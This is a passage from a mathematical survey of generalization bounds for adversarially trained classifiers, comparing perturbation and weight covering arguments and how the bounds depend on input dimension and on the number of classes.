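The first inequality holds because the worst setting has a grid point nearby. The second is Lemma 4.2 applied to the grid. Together they show that $\max_{\hat\Omega}g_{\hat f}$, which involves only finitely many inputs, is within $\zeta$ of the adversarial loss of $f$. In terms of covering numbers,

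$$\mathcal N_\infty(\tilde{\mathcal H},\zeta;S)\le\mathcal N_\infty(\mathcal H,\zeta/2;\hat S),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the class of ordinary losses.

The subscript $\infty$ means that the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any member of the sample, instead of their root-mean-square difference. The root mean square would not be enough, because the attacker can choose the grid point where two networks' losses differ most. If the losses differ by 1 at one grid point out of a million and agree at the rest, their root-mean-square distance is only 0.001.

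For a loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 4.8 puts this covering number into Dudley's integral. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{8\alpha+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log\mathcal N_\infty(\mathcal H,\zeta/2;\hat S)}\,d\zeta\Big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the maximum now appears only in the training loss. We can therefore use any bound on sup-norm covering numbers for ordinary training, whether the model is linear, a kernel method or a deep network. We can also use a weight cover. It is accurate at every input of bounded length, so Lemma 4.2 applies to it directly, without a grid of perturbations.

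### Why an exponentially large grid costs only $\sqrt d$

For an additive attack, $\Omega$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. By the basic estimate for covering a ball, the grid needs at most $(6\lambda\varepsilon/\zeta)^d$ points. For MNIST, $d=784$ and $n=60{,}000$. If $6\lambda\varepsilon/\zeta=1{,}000$, each image has up to $10^{2352}$ perturbed copies.

The bound survives this because sup-norm covering numbers can depend very weakly on the number of inputs. For linear functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2\le a$, on $N$ inputs of length at most $b$, Mustafa and colleagues use a bound that Zhang proved in 2002:

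$$\log\mathcal N_\infty\le\frac{36a^2b^2}{\zeta^2}\,\log\Big(2\Big\lceil\frac{4ab}{\zeta}+2\Big\rceil N+1\Big).$$

Roughly, a combination of about $a^2b^2/\zeta^2$ of the $N$ inputs can approximate $w$ to within $\zeta$ on all of them. Each input in the combination is one of $N$ choices, so it adds $\log N$ to the logarithm of the covering number.

The extended sample has $N=n(6\lambda\varepsilon/\zeta)^d$ members, so

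$$\log N=\log n+d\log\frac{6\lambda\varepsilon}{\zeta}.$$

In the example, this raises the logarithm from 11 to about 5,430. Dudley's integral takes the square root of the covering number's logarithm, so the complexity bound becomes about 22 times larger. The number of copies is exponential in $d$, so its logarithm is proportional to $d$ and the square root of that logarithm is proportional to $\sqrt d$.

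The constant $\lambda$ also enters only through a logarithm, which helps because for a deep network $\lambda$ contains a product of norms and can be very large.

### The bound for deep networks

For deep networks the sup-norm covering bound comes from Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*. Let $s_j$ bound the spectral norm of layer $j$, except in the last layer, where $s_l$ bounds the Euclidean length of the longest row. As before, $M_j$ bounds the Frobenius norm. The loss is the margin loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the correct class's lead over the runner-up rises from 0 to $\gamma$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, Corollary 5.15 of Mustafa and colleagues bounds the robust generalization gap by

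$$\frac{C\,l\,(B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=1}^ls_j\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{M_j^2}{s_j^2}}\;\sqrt{\log(n^2Q)+d\log(6\lambda\varepsilon n)}\;\log n,$$

plus $8/n$ and the usual confidence term. Here $C$ is an unspecified constant and $Q$ collects widths, norms and $1/\gamma$, which matter little inside a logarithm. The number of classes also appears only inside logarithms. (The printed corollary divides $\lambda$ by $\gamma$ inside the logarithm, although $\lambda$ already contains that factor.)

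The Lipschitz constant is

$$\lambda=\frac2\gamma\,\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}\,\sqrt{h_1}\,\prod_{j=2}^ls_j,$$

with $\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}$ replaced by its bound over the class. Changing every pixel by at most $t$ changes each neuron's input in the first layer by at most $\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}t$. The factor $\sqrt{h_1}$ converts this to a Euclidean length, and the later layers stretch the length by at most their spectral norms.

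The ratio $M_j^2/s_j^2$ measures how many directions a layer uses. It is 1 for a matrix of rank one, 256 for the identity matrix of size 256, and never more than the rank. The bound adds these ratios across layers but multiplies the spectral norms, so using many directions in every layer increases the bound far less than it would increase a product of Frobenius norms.

The proof has a gap because the corollary assumes bounds on the hidden layers' Frobenius norms, while the covering lemma requires bounds on their $(2,1)$-norms, which add up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows. A Frobenius-norm bound is enough only for the last layer. Ledent and colleagues point out this difference and note that converting a hidden layer's norm can introduce a factor of the square root of its width. The corollary becomes correct if $M_j$ bounds the $(2,1)$-norm for every hidden layer.

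This correction affects a comparison with the earlier result for one hidden layer. Mustafa and colleagues describe their dependence on the width as logarithmic, compared with the $\sqrt{h_1}$ in Awasthi and colleagues' bound. Suppose that all $h_1$ neurons contribute equally, so that each product $|u_j|\|w_j\|_2$ equals $\Lambda W/h_1$. The corrected bound then contains the factor

$$\Big(\sum_j\|w_j\|_2\Big)\|u\|_2\ge\sqrt{h_1}\,\Lambda W,$$

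however we rescale the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. For such networks, both bounds grow like $\sqrt{dh_1}$, up to logarithms. The newer bound escapes the dependence on width only when a few neurons do most of the work.

### Two different factors of $\sqrt d$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\sqrt d$ appears twice in the corollary. The one in $B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ is the usual factor from measuring the perturbation in Euclidean length, and it multiplies only the attack radius. This factor disappears under an $\ell_2$ attack.

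The other factor comes from the grid and multiplies the whole bound, including the part due to $B$. It remains under an $\ell_2$ attack because the perturbation ball still has $d$ dimensions.

The factor introduced by the grid can be an artefact of the method, as it is for linear classifiers. In that case the perturbation cover gives an attack term of order $M\varepsilon d/\sqrt n$, whereas the tight term, due to Yin and colleagues, is of order $M\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge the extra $\sqrt d$ and explain that the earlier proofs avoid a grid by using the closed form of the attack.

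The grid is also unnecessary at coarse resolutions. If $\zeta\ge2\lambda\varepsilon$, the unperturbed input alone is close enough to every perturbed input, and the adversarial loss class needs no larger a cover than the ordinary one. The grid therefore adds a dependence on $d$ only to the part of Dudley's integral below $2\lambda\varepsilon$. However, for a network whose loss has Lipschitz constant 8 and an attack of radius 0.5, $2\lambda\varepsilon$ is 8, which is above the largest possible loss of 1, so every resolution in the integral needs the grid.

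Mustafa and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the input first. If a fixed linear map reduces each image to $d'$ numbers before it enters the network, we can put the grid on the perturbations of those numbers, and $\sqrt{d'}$ replaces $\sqrt d$. They expect something similar for models that reduce the dimension themselves. A learned first layer makes this harder, because the directions that matter then depend on the weights, but the grid must be the same for every network in the class.

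### Rotating and shearing an image

The grid has one dimension for each parameter the attacker controls. An attacker who rotates or shears an image may change almost every pixel, but a $2\times2$ matrix describes the whole change.

Mustafa and colleagues treat an image as a square of $\sqrt d$ by $\sqrt d$ pixels. For each pixel in the new image, the matrix $\omega$ gives a position in the old one. That position usually falls between pixels, so the new pixel's value is a weighted average of the nearest old values. Changing every entry of the matrix by at most $t$ changes each pixel's value by at most $4\sqrt d\,\|x\|_1t$. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the size of the image, since a slight rotation moves pixels far from its centre further than those near it.

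This Lipschitz constant can be large, but the grid has only four dimensions. The term $d\log(6\lambda\varepsilon n)$ in Corollary 5.20 therefore becomes four times a logarithm, and $d$ appears only inside that logarithm. The term $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ also disappears, leaving $B$ as the measure of input size. In the numerical example, if the attacker's grid needs ten million points along each of the four parameters, the logarithm of the extended sample's size rises from 11 to about 75, and the complexity bound grows by a factor of 2.6 instead of 22.

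Treating the same attack as an additive one would give a poor bound. A slight rotation can move the edge of a bright shape across a pixel and change that pixel's value from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ ball that contains such rotated images may therefore need radius 1, and it would then contain every possible image.

The corollary needs one repair, because its proof relies on the false claim that no matrix with entries of size at most $\varepsilon$ can increase an image's Euclidean norm more than fourfold. The claim is reasonable for rotations and moderate shears, which preserve area, but the set also includes magnifications. If an image has a single bright pixel in the corner where the coordinates start, the matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere spreads that pixel over many positions and multiplies the norm by about 6.7. Limiting the magnification fixes the proof and keeps the number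 of parameters at four.

Mustafa and colleagues present their result as the first generalization bound for an attack other than adding noise from an $\ell_p$ ball. Covering the weights also works for such attacks, although Mustafa et al. considered it unclear how existing methods could handle them. The weight cover needs only a bound on the length of a rotated image, so it does not take advantage of the attacker having only four parameters.

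### Which cover gives the smaller bound?

Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a Frobenius bound four times its spectral bound. The product of the Frobenius bounds is then $4^{10}$, or about a million, times the product of the spectral bounds. The perturbation cover pays for the difference between the norms only through

$$\sqrt{\sum_jM_j^2/s_j^2}=\sqrt{160}\approx12.6.$$

Against Theorem 7 of Xiao and colleagues as published, this is a decisive advantage.

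Most of the advantage comes from the choice of norm, though, and the weight cover can use spectral norms too, with the same number of grid points. Both bounds then contain the same product of spectral norms and the same input length, and the comparison comes down to the remaining factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the weight cover pays $\sqrt k$ for a network with $k$ weights. The perturbation cover pays $l\sqrt{q\sum_jM_j^2/s_j^2}$ for an attack with $q$ parameters. The weight cover therefore gives the smaller bound when

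$$k<q\,l^2\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{M_j^2}{s_j^2}.$$

For the ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 49 million weights under an additive attack, which has $q=3072$ parameters, and 64,000 under rotation and shearing.

The constants also matter. For a network with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of width 1,000, one output and about 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 examples, the factors other than input length, spectral norms and $1/\sqrt n$ come to about 290,000 for the weight cover and $290{,}000\,C$ for the perturbation cover. These figures take the logarithm to be about 15 per dimension of the grid. Mustafa and colleagues do not give $C$ for networks. For linear classifiers, multiplying out the constants in their proof gives 576.

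The weight cover gains more if we also stop Dudley's integral at the range of the loss, because this moves the product of norms inside a logarithm. But for the perturbation cover, the product stays in front of the integral wherever the integral stops, because the square root of the log covering number is proportional to the norm product divided by $\zeta$. With all spectral bounds equal to 1, $\gamma=1$ and images of length up to 30, the thresholds become much higher.

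| The weight cover gives the smaller bound below this many weights | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Rotation and shearing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cover with spectral norms | 49 million | 64,000 |
| The same, stopping at the range of the loss | 49 billion | 58 million |

These thresholds ignore constants and logarithms and use the Frobenius norms in the printed corollary. They would be higher with the $(2,1)$-norms that the proof requires. The thresholds in the second row also scale with the square of the product of the spectral norms, so they become about a million times larger if every layer has spectral norm 2.

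The perturbation cover is therefore most useful for very wide networks with small norms, and for attacks with few parameters. It can also take advantage of small weights, which a parameter count does not reflect. Ledent and colleagues measure the distance of each layer's weights from their initial values, so their bound for ordinary training tends to zero as the weights approach those values. For an additive attack on a network of moderate size, the weight cover is usually the better choice, provided we use spectral norms and the range of the loss.

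### A faster rate when the training loss is zero

All the bounds so far fall no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For smooth losses, Mustafa and colleagues prove a bound that falls like $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, if the network has zero adversarial loss on the training data.

The ordinary margin loss has a corner where it reaches zero. The smooth version replaces the straight line with a curve that is flat at both ends: if the correct class leads by $\gamma t$ with $0<t<1$, the loss is $1-3t^2+2t^3$. Near zero loss the slope is small. Precisely, if every score changes by at most $a$, the loss changes by at most

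$$\kappa a\sqrt{\text{the larger of the two losses}},\qquad\kappa=\frac{4\sqrt6}\gamma.$$

Taking the maximum over perturbations preserves this inequality.

The argument exploits it by considering only networks whose average adversarial training loss is at most $r$. If two of these networks have scores within $a$ of each other on the extended sample, their adversarial losses differ by at most about $\kappa a\sqrt{2r}$ in root mean square. A small $r$ thus allows a coarser cover of the scores. If the logarithm of the covering number for the scores is at most $V/\zeta^2$ at resolution $\zeta$, the restricted class has complexity of order $\kappa\sqrt{rV/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

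The next step is to find the value of $r$ at which this complexity equals $r$ itself. Solving $r=\kappa\sqrt{rV/n}$ gives $r^*=\kappa^2V/n$. Theorem 6.8 combines this with a confidence term of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$, which we include in $r^*$, and yields a bound of the form

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\lesssim r^*+\sqrt{\tilde R_n(f)\,r^*}.$$

When the training loss is zero, only $r^*$ remains in the bound. Earlier fast rates for adversarial learning applied to linear or kernel models and needed assumptions about the data distribution, such as Gaussian or separable classes. The new theorem needs no such assumption, and Mustafa and colleagues describe it as the first fast rate for adversarially trained deep networks.

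Zero loss is a demanding condition, however, because every training example must have a margin of at least $\gamma$ under every allowed perturbation. A network that classifies 96% of the training images correctly under attack has an adversarial training loss of at least 0.04. The second term is then at least $0.2\sqrt{r^*}$, so the improvement is at most a factor of five, and the rate is again $1/\sqrt n$. At 80% accuracy, the improvement is at most a factor of about 2.2.

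A fast rate also helps only when the slow-rate bound is already small. Apart from constants and logarithms, the fast-rate bound is the square of the slow-rate bound, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, but 100 becomes 10,000. The constants in Theorem 6.8 are large. The product of the main ones is about 16 million, so even ignoring the logarithms, the bound is below one only if $n$ exceeds 16 million times $V/\gamma^2$. For an additive attack, $V$ contains a factor of $d$.

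### Later uses of the same recipe

Because the argument separates the attack from the model, it can extend to other learning problems. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Representation Learning* (NeurIPS 2024) applies the idea to models that learn shared features from several tasks and reuse them for a new one. Two covering lemmas replace the adversarial loss class with the ordinary class on an enlarged sample. The resulting bound is the worst-case Rademacher complexity of the ordinary class times a factor for the attack, which grows like $\sqrt{d\log d}$ for many common attacks. For smooth, nonnegative losses, the bound also has the form needed for fast rates.

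*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (August 2024) changes the attacker's problem instead of the model, by studying a regularised form of the adversarial risk. Its Proposition 5 bounds the covering number of the resulting class by that of the losses viewed as functions on the perturbation set, as in Lemma 4.2. The argument carries over because the regularised maximum, like the ordinary one, changes by at most $\zeta$ if the loss changes by at most $\zeta$ at every perturbation. This requires that the regulariser not depend on the network.

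### Who proved the first direct bound for deep networks?

Mustafa et al. and Xiao et al. both claim to have been first. Mustafa et al.'s ICML paper of July 2022 states that its bounds are the first for deep networks to apply directly to the adversarial loss. Xiao et al. posted the preprint with their weight cover on 27 November 2022. The 2026 journal version does not cite the ICML paper, and still calls its result the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks, a problem it describes as unsolved since 2018.

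Jiancong Xiao and Ruoyu Sun, two of its authors, knew of the earlier paper by 2024. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues list Mustafa and colleagues' result as a bound for deep networks under the true adversarial loss, but say that it came after their own. A 2021 manuscript may explain this. Mustafa and colleagues cite it with the same title and the same four authors as the journal article. Xiao and colleagues may therefore have had their bound before July 2022, but the citation does not show that the manuscript contained the theorem for deep networks.

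Mustafa and colleagues published a direct bound for deep networks before the preprint of November 2022, which used a different method. Their bound still counts as the earlier one even though one work bounds the generalization gap and the other the adversarial Rademacher complexity, because the proof of Theorem 4.8 bounds the complexity as a step toward bounding the gap. The mistake about Frobenius norms doesn't change the order either, since the corrected corollary is still a direct bound for networks of any depth.

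## How do the bounds depend on the number of classes?

Most of the networks so far had a single output, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten and some classifiers have thousands. Published adversarial bounds grow with the number of classes $K$ at rates from $K\sqrt K$ down to $\log K$. Much of this variation comes from how each theorem limits the last layer's weights. The $\log K$ rate holds only if the norm of the whole last layer stays fixed as $K$ grows. Separating more classes by the same margin requires a larger norm, and accounting for this increase changes the rate from $\log K$ to $\sqrt K$.

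### The margin loss

With $K$ classes, the network outputs a vector $z=f(x)$ of $K$ scores and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the correct class's lead over the runner-up,

$$m(z,y)=z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k,$$

and the prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The margin loss is $\ell(z,y)=\phi_\gamma(m(z,y))$, where

$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1&t\le0\\1-t/\gamma&0<t<\gamma\\0&t\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

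Suppose that no score differs by more than $t$ between two vectors $a$ and $b$. The correct class's score then changes by at most $t$. The runner-up's score also changes by at most $t$, even if a different class becomes the runner-up, because two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between their entries. The margin therefore changes by at most $2t$, and since $\phi_\gamma$ has slope at most $1/\gamma$,

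$$|\ell(a,y)-\ell(b,y)|\le\frac2\gamma\,\max_k|a_k-b_k|.$$

The loss is $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz in the sup norm for any number of classes. This constant is the best possible, because raising the correct score by $t$ and lowering the runner-up by $t$ changes the margin by exactly $2t$. Xiao and colleagues also use $2/\gamma$ in the Euclidean norm, but $\sqrt2/\gamma$ is enough, because the margin changes by at most the sum of the changes in two scores.

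The margin loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input and 0 whenever the margin is at least $\gamma$. Yin and colleagues combine these facts with their general theorem. For any $\gamma$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\text{some }x'\in U(x)\text{ is misclassified}\big]\le\hat p_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

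where $\hat p_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples on which some allowed perturbation brings the margin down to $\gamma$ or below. A larger $\gamma$ raises this fraction and lowers the bounds on the complexity, which contain $1/\gamma$. For a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, we can compute $\hat p_\gamma(f)$ exactly, because the attacker can reduce the lead over class $k$ by $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1$ and no more.

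### Contraction with several outputs

In the binary case, the contraction lemma removes $\phi$ and leaves the complexity of a single output. With $K$ outputs, the oldest of several approaches, due to Koltchinskii and Panchenko, bounds the complexity of a maximum of $K$ functions by the sum of their $K$ separate complexities. Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017) explain why this is loose in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*. Suppose two classes have one weight each, with $w_1^2+w_2^2\le1$. Bounding the two complexities separately allows $w_1=w_2=1$, which violates the constraint. With $K$ classes, the separate bounds allow weight vectors up to $\sqrt K$ times too long.

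A vector contraction inequality keeps the outputs together. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, proved that if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm of the scores, then

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\le\sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^K\sigma_{ik}f_k(x_i).$$

The right-hand side has a separate random sign for every pair of example and class. $K$ does not appear as a factor, and its effect depends on the function class. For linear classifiers $f(x)=Wx$ with $\|W\|_F\le M$, Maurer bounds the double sum by $MB\sqrt{K/n}$. If each class's weight vector is instead chosen independently of the others, the double sum equals the sum of the $K$ separate complexities, and the inequality does not improve on the older method.

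The margin loss has the stronger property of being Lipschitz in the sup norm. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, use this to prove

$$\mathfrak R_S(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le C\,L\,\sqrt K\;\max_k\bar{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F_k)\;\log^{3/2+\eta}\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\max_k\bar{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F_k)}\Big)$$

for any $\eta>0$. Here $\mathcal F_k$ contains the $k$-th outputs, $\beta$ bounds the scores and the loss, and $\bar{\mathfrak R}_n$ is the worst-case complexity, meaning the largest over all samples of size $n$. The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from covering numbers. If we cover each output separately in the sup norm and combine the covers in every possible way, the logarithm of the number of combinations is at most $K$ times the largest of the separate logarithms. Dudley's integral then takes the square root.

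We can't replace the worst-case complexity with the complexity on the actual sample. In Foster and Rakhlin's counterexample, the sample consists of $K$ equal groups. Output $k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ on group $k$ and zero on the others, and the loss is the largest output. Each output has complexity at most $1/\sqrt{nK}$ on this sample, because it is nonzero on only one group. The maximum has complexity at least $\sqrt{K/8n}$, so it is at least $K/\sqrt8$ times as large. For classes limited only by norms, using the worst-case complexity makes little difference, since the usual bounds on their complexity hold for every sample.

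Lei and colleagues also use sup-norm covers, but they cover all the outputs at once. Write the weight vectors of a linear classifier one after another as a single vector of length $Kd$. To read off the score for class $k$, take its inner product with an input that contains $x$ in block $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The $K$ scores on $n$ examples thus become one linear function evaluated on $nK$ points, and padding with zeros does not lengthen the inputs. In their Theorem 5,

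$$\mathfrak R_S(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le16L\sqrt{K\log2}\;\bar{\mathfrak R}_{nK}\Big(1+\log_2^{3/2}\frac{MBn\sqrt K}{\bar{\mathfrak R}_{nK}}\Big),$$

where $\bar{\mathfrak R}_{nK}$ is the worst-case complexity of the single linear function on $nK$ points. The $\sqrt K$ in front looks no better than Foster and Rakhlin's. But when one Frobenius bound $M$ limits the whole matrix, $\bar{\mathfrak R}_{nK}\le MB/\sqrt{nK}$, so the two factors of $\sqrt K$ cancel and $K$ remains only inside the logarithm. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025) relies on the same kind of extended sample for ordinary training.

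The table compares the methods for linear classifiers, leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor $B/(\gamma\sqrt n)$.

| Method | Norm at most $M$ for the whole matrix | Norm at most $W$ for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate complexities | $KM$ | $KW$ |
| Maurer | $\sqrt K\,M$ | $KW$ |
| Foster and Rakhlin | $\sqrt K\,M$ | $\sqrt K\,W$ |
| Lei and colleagues | $M$ | $\sqrt K\,W$ |

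*A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) describes the dependence on $K$ as improving over time from linear to square-root to logarithmic. This is accurate for the middle column, but the best rate in the last column is still $\sqrt K$.

The bound in Theorem 5 grows only logarithmically with the number of classes, but it is much larger than the bound from Maurer's inequality when there are few classes. With $M=1$, $B=10$, $\gamma=1$ and $n=60{,}000$, Maurer's inequality bounds the complexity for ten classes by 0.26, while Theorem 5 gives about 155. Maurer's bound remains smaller up to about 20 million classes.

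### Perturbations as extra outputs

The same framework covers an attacker with a finite list of $G$ perturbations. For each example, the network produces $KG$ numbers, one for every pair of class and perturbation. If none of them changes by more than $t$, the loss at each perturbation changes by at most $2t/\gamma$, and so does the largest of these losses, which is the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss is therefore $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz in the sup norm of all $KG$ numbers. Mustafa and colleagues describe their method as treating adversarial learning like a problem with many labels.

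All the inequalities above now apply, with $KG$ in place of $K$. With $K=10$ and a grid of $10^6$ perturbations, there are ten million outputs. An inequality that introduces a factor of the square root of the number of outputs multiplies the bound by about 3,160. With a cover on the extended sample, the bound depends on the number of outputs through $\log(nKG)$. At $n=60{,}000$, going from one perturbation to a million raises this logarithm from 13.3 to 27.1, so its square root grows by a factor of only 1.4.

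A grid of $10^6$ perturbations is small, because it allows only about 32 values for each of the four parameters of a rotation or shear. For an additive attack on 784 pixels, even two values per pixel give $2^{784}\approx10^{236}$ perturbations. Its square root is about $10^{118}$, while its natural logarithm is about 543. An inequality with a factor of the square root of the number of outputs therefore gives a bound exponential in $d$.

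Maurer's inequality gives this large factor even for a linear classifier, where a single matrix determines all the outputs. Its right-hand side has an independent random sign for each perturbation of each example, although neighbouring perturbations produce almost the same scores. With $\|W\|_F\le M$ and perturbed inputs of length at most $\bar B$, the bound is

$$\frac{2M\bar B}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{KG}{n}}.$$

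Foster and Rakhlin's inequality has a similar weakness because it combines separate covers as if each perturbation had its own network. A cover on the extended sample avoids this by approximating one network at all the points together.

For ordinary training with few classes, though, Maurer's inequality is far better. The next table gives the number of examples needed to bring the complexity of a ten-class linear classifier below one half, as in the earlier examples. It assumes $M=1$, $B=10$, $\gamma=1$ and perturbations of length at most 0.5. The second row uses Zhang's covering bound for linear functions and Massart's lemma at the best single resolution.

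| Method | No attacker | $10^6$ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer's inequality | 16,000 | 18 billion |
| Cover on the extended sample | 49 million | 83 million |

Vector contraction can still be useful when the attacker has only a few perturbations to choose from. Foster and Rakhlin list robust learning among the applications of Maurer's inequality and cite a 2019 paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, who allow a finite number of perturbations per example. Xiao and colleagues object that the resulting bound depends on that number, whereas the usual perturbation set is infinite.

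### Comparing the adversarial bounds

Yin and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers linear classifiers under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, with a norm limit $W$ on each class's weight vector. For Euclidean norms, the part of the bound that comes from the complexity is

$$\frac{2KW}{\gamma}\Bigg[\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{Kd}{n}}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_2\Bigg].$$

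The attack term grows like $K\sqrt K$. The data term does too when the classes are of equal size, because each of the $K$ norms is then about $B\sqrt{n/K}$. The same paper's bound for ordinary training, $4KWB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, grows only like $K$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the adversarial bound covers the same case but is about $\sqrt K/2$ times as large, or about 16 times for a thousand classes, so the extra $\sqrt K$ in the data term comes from the proof.

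Mustafa and colleagues report that their own bounds depend on the number of classes $K$ as $\log K$, compared with $K\sqrt K$ for Yin and colleagues and $K$ for Khim and Loh. The figure for Khim and Loh is uncertain, because Yin and colleagues describe that work as dealing only with binary classification. The two descriptions may refer to different versions. Mustafa and colleagues also attribute $K\sqrt K$ to the 2021 manuscript by Xiao and colleagues, but the published theorem has no such factor.

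The claim that all earlier results grow at least like $\sqrt K$ does not account for a bound by Yin and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer. Their Theorem 8 contains $K$ explicitly only inside a logarithm, although it applies to the surrogate loss from the semidefinite relaxation. It also depends on $K$ through the norms of the last layer, including the sum of the lengths of the $K$ class vectors. If each vector has length $W$, that sum is $KW$, and the bound grows like $K$.

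More recent adversarial bounds mostly use the older tools. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) has a factor $K$ in front of the complexity. The paper concludes that the required sample grows linearly with the number of classes, but if the complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$, keeping the bound constant takes a sample proportional to $K^2$. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) removes the maximum over classes with a lemma about maxima and the contraction lemma for single outputs. It then separates the effect of the attack from the ordinary complexity and uses a covering argument only for the effect of the attack. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) outlines how to extend its results on robust classifiers from two classes to many, which again introduces a factor linear in the number of classes.

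### Does $\log K$ survive?

For linear classifiers, Mustafa and colleagues' bound contains $K$ inside

$$\sqrt{\log K+\log n+d\log(\cdots)},$$

so the explicit dependence is even weaker than $\log K$. In the earlier MNIST example the expression under the root is about 5,430, and going from 10 to 1,000 classes adds 4.6 to it. But the bound is also proportional to $MB/\gamma$, where $M$ limits the Frobenius norm of the whole weight matrix. The dependence on $K$ is logarithmic only if this ratio stays fixed as classes are added.

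It cannot stay fixed for a classifier that works. Suppose that for each class $k$ there is at least one training example $v_k$ on which the margin is at least $\gamma$, and that these examples have length at most $B$. For any two classes $j$ and $k$,

$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot v_k\ge\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad(w_j-w_k)\cdot v_j\ge\gamma.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_k-w_j)\cdot(v_k-v_j)\ge2\gamma$. Since $v_k$ and $v_j$ are at most $2B$ apart, $\|w_k-w_j\|_2\ge\gamma/B$. The squared distances between all pairs of the $K$ weight vectors add up to at most $K\|W\|_F^2$, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so

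$$\frac{\|W\|_F\,B}{\gamma}\ge\sqrt{\frac{K-1}2}.$$

The factor treated as a constant in the theorem is therefore at least 2.1 for ten classes and 22 for a thousand. If some class has no example with margin $\gamma$, the inequality may fail, but then every training example in that class counts as an error in $\hat p_\gamma(f)$. The argument does not involve the attacker, so it also applies to the logarithmic bounds of Lei and colleagues for ordinary training.

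With a fixed length $W$ per class, the bound of Mustafa and colleagues grows like $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms, and that of Yin and colleagues grows like $K\sqrt K$. The method of Mustafa and colleagues therefore removes a factor of $K$ but adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the grid. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of Yin and colleagues is smaller when $K<\sqrt d$, the condition Mustafa and colleagues give. MNIST meets this condition, with $K=10$ and $\sqrt d=28$.

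The same thing happens in their bound for deep networks. The inputs to the last layer have length at most $B$ times the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms, and the argument above applies with this bound in place of $B$. In the corollary, the last layer contributes $M_l^2/s_l^2$ to a sum over layers, where $M_l$ is its Frobenius norm and $s_l$ is the length of its longest row. If all $K$ rows have the same length, this ratio is $K$. For a ten-layer network whose nine hidden layers each have a ratio of 16, the square root of the sum is then $\sqrt{144+K}$. This rises from 12.4 at ten classes to 33.8 at a thousand, and for larger $K$ it grows like $\sqrt K$.

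### The weight cover with many classes

Theorem 11 of Xiao and colleagues needs no contraction inequality, because a grid over the weights approximates all $K$ scores at once. The proof for one output still works, with $2/\gamma$ as the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The bound is the same as in their Theorem 7, with $48/\gamma$ in place of $24L_\phi$. With the sharper Euclidean constant $\sqrt2/\gamma$, the 48 becomes 34. Xiao and colleagues warn that the bound still depends on the number of classes, even though it has no separate factor $K$. The last layer has $h_l=K$ outputs and therefore $Kh_{l-1}$ weights, and its norm bound $M_l$ may also have to grow with $K$.

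The earlier three-layer network, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of width 256, now has $K$ outputs. As before, every $M_j=2$, $B=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $n=60{,}000$, with $\gamma=1$. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes raises the number of weights from 268,800 to 522,240, which multiplies the bound by 1.4. If each class's weight vector keeps the same length, $M_l$ also rises from 2 to 20, which multiplies the bound by another 10.

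Measuring the last layer by its spectral norm can remove the factor of 10, because this norm need not grow like $\sqrt K$ when the weight vectors point in different directions. In this example, a thousand vectors of the same length as before can be arranged so that the spectral norm is at most 2. This improves only the bound for the weight cover, because the perturbation cover also depends on the last layer's Frobenius norm.

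Using the range of the loss, which moves the product of norms inside a logarithm, also helps.

| Bound on the complexity | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
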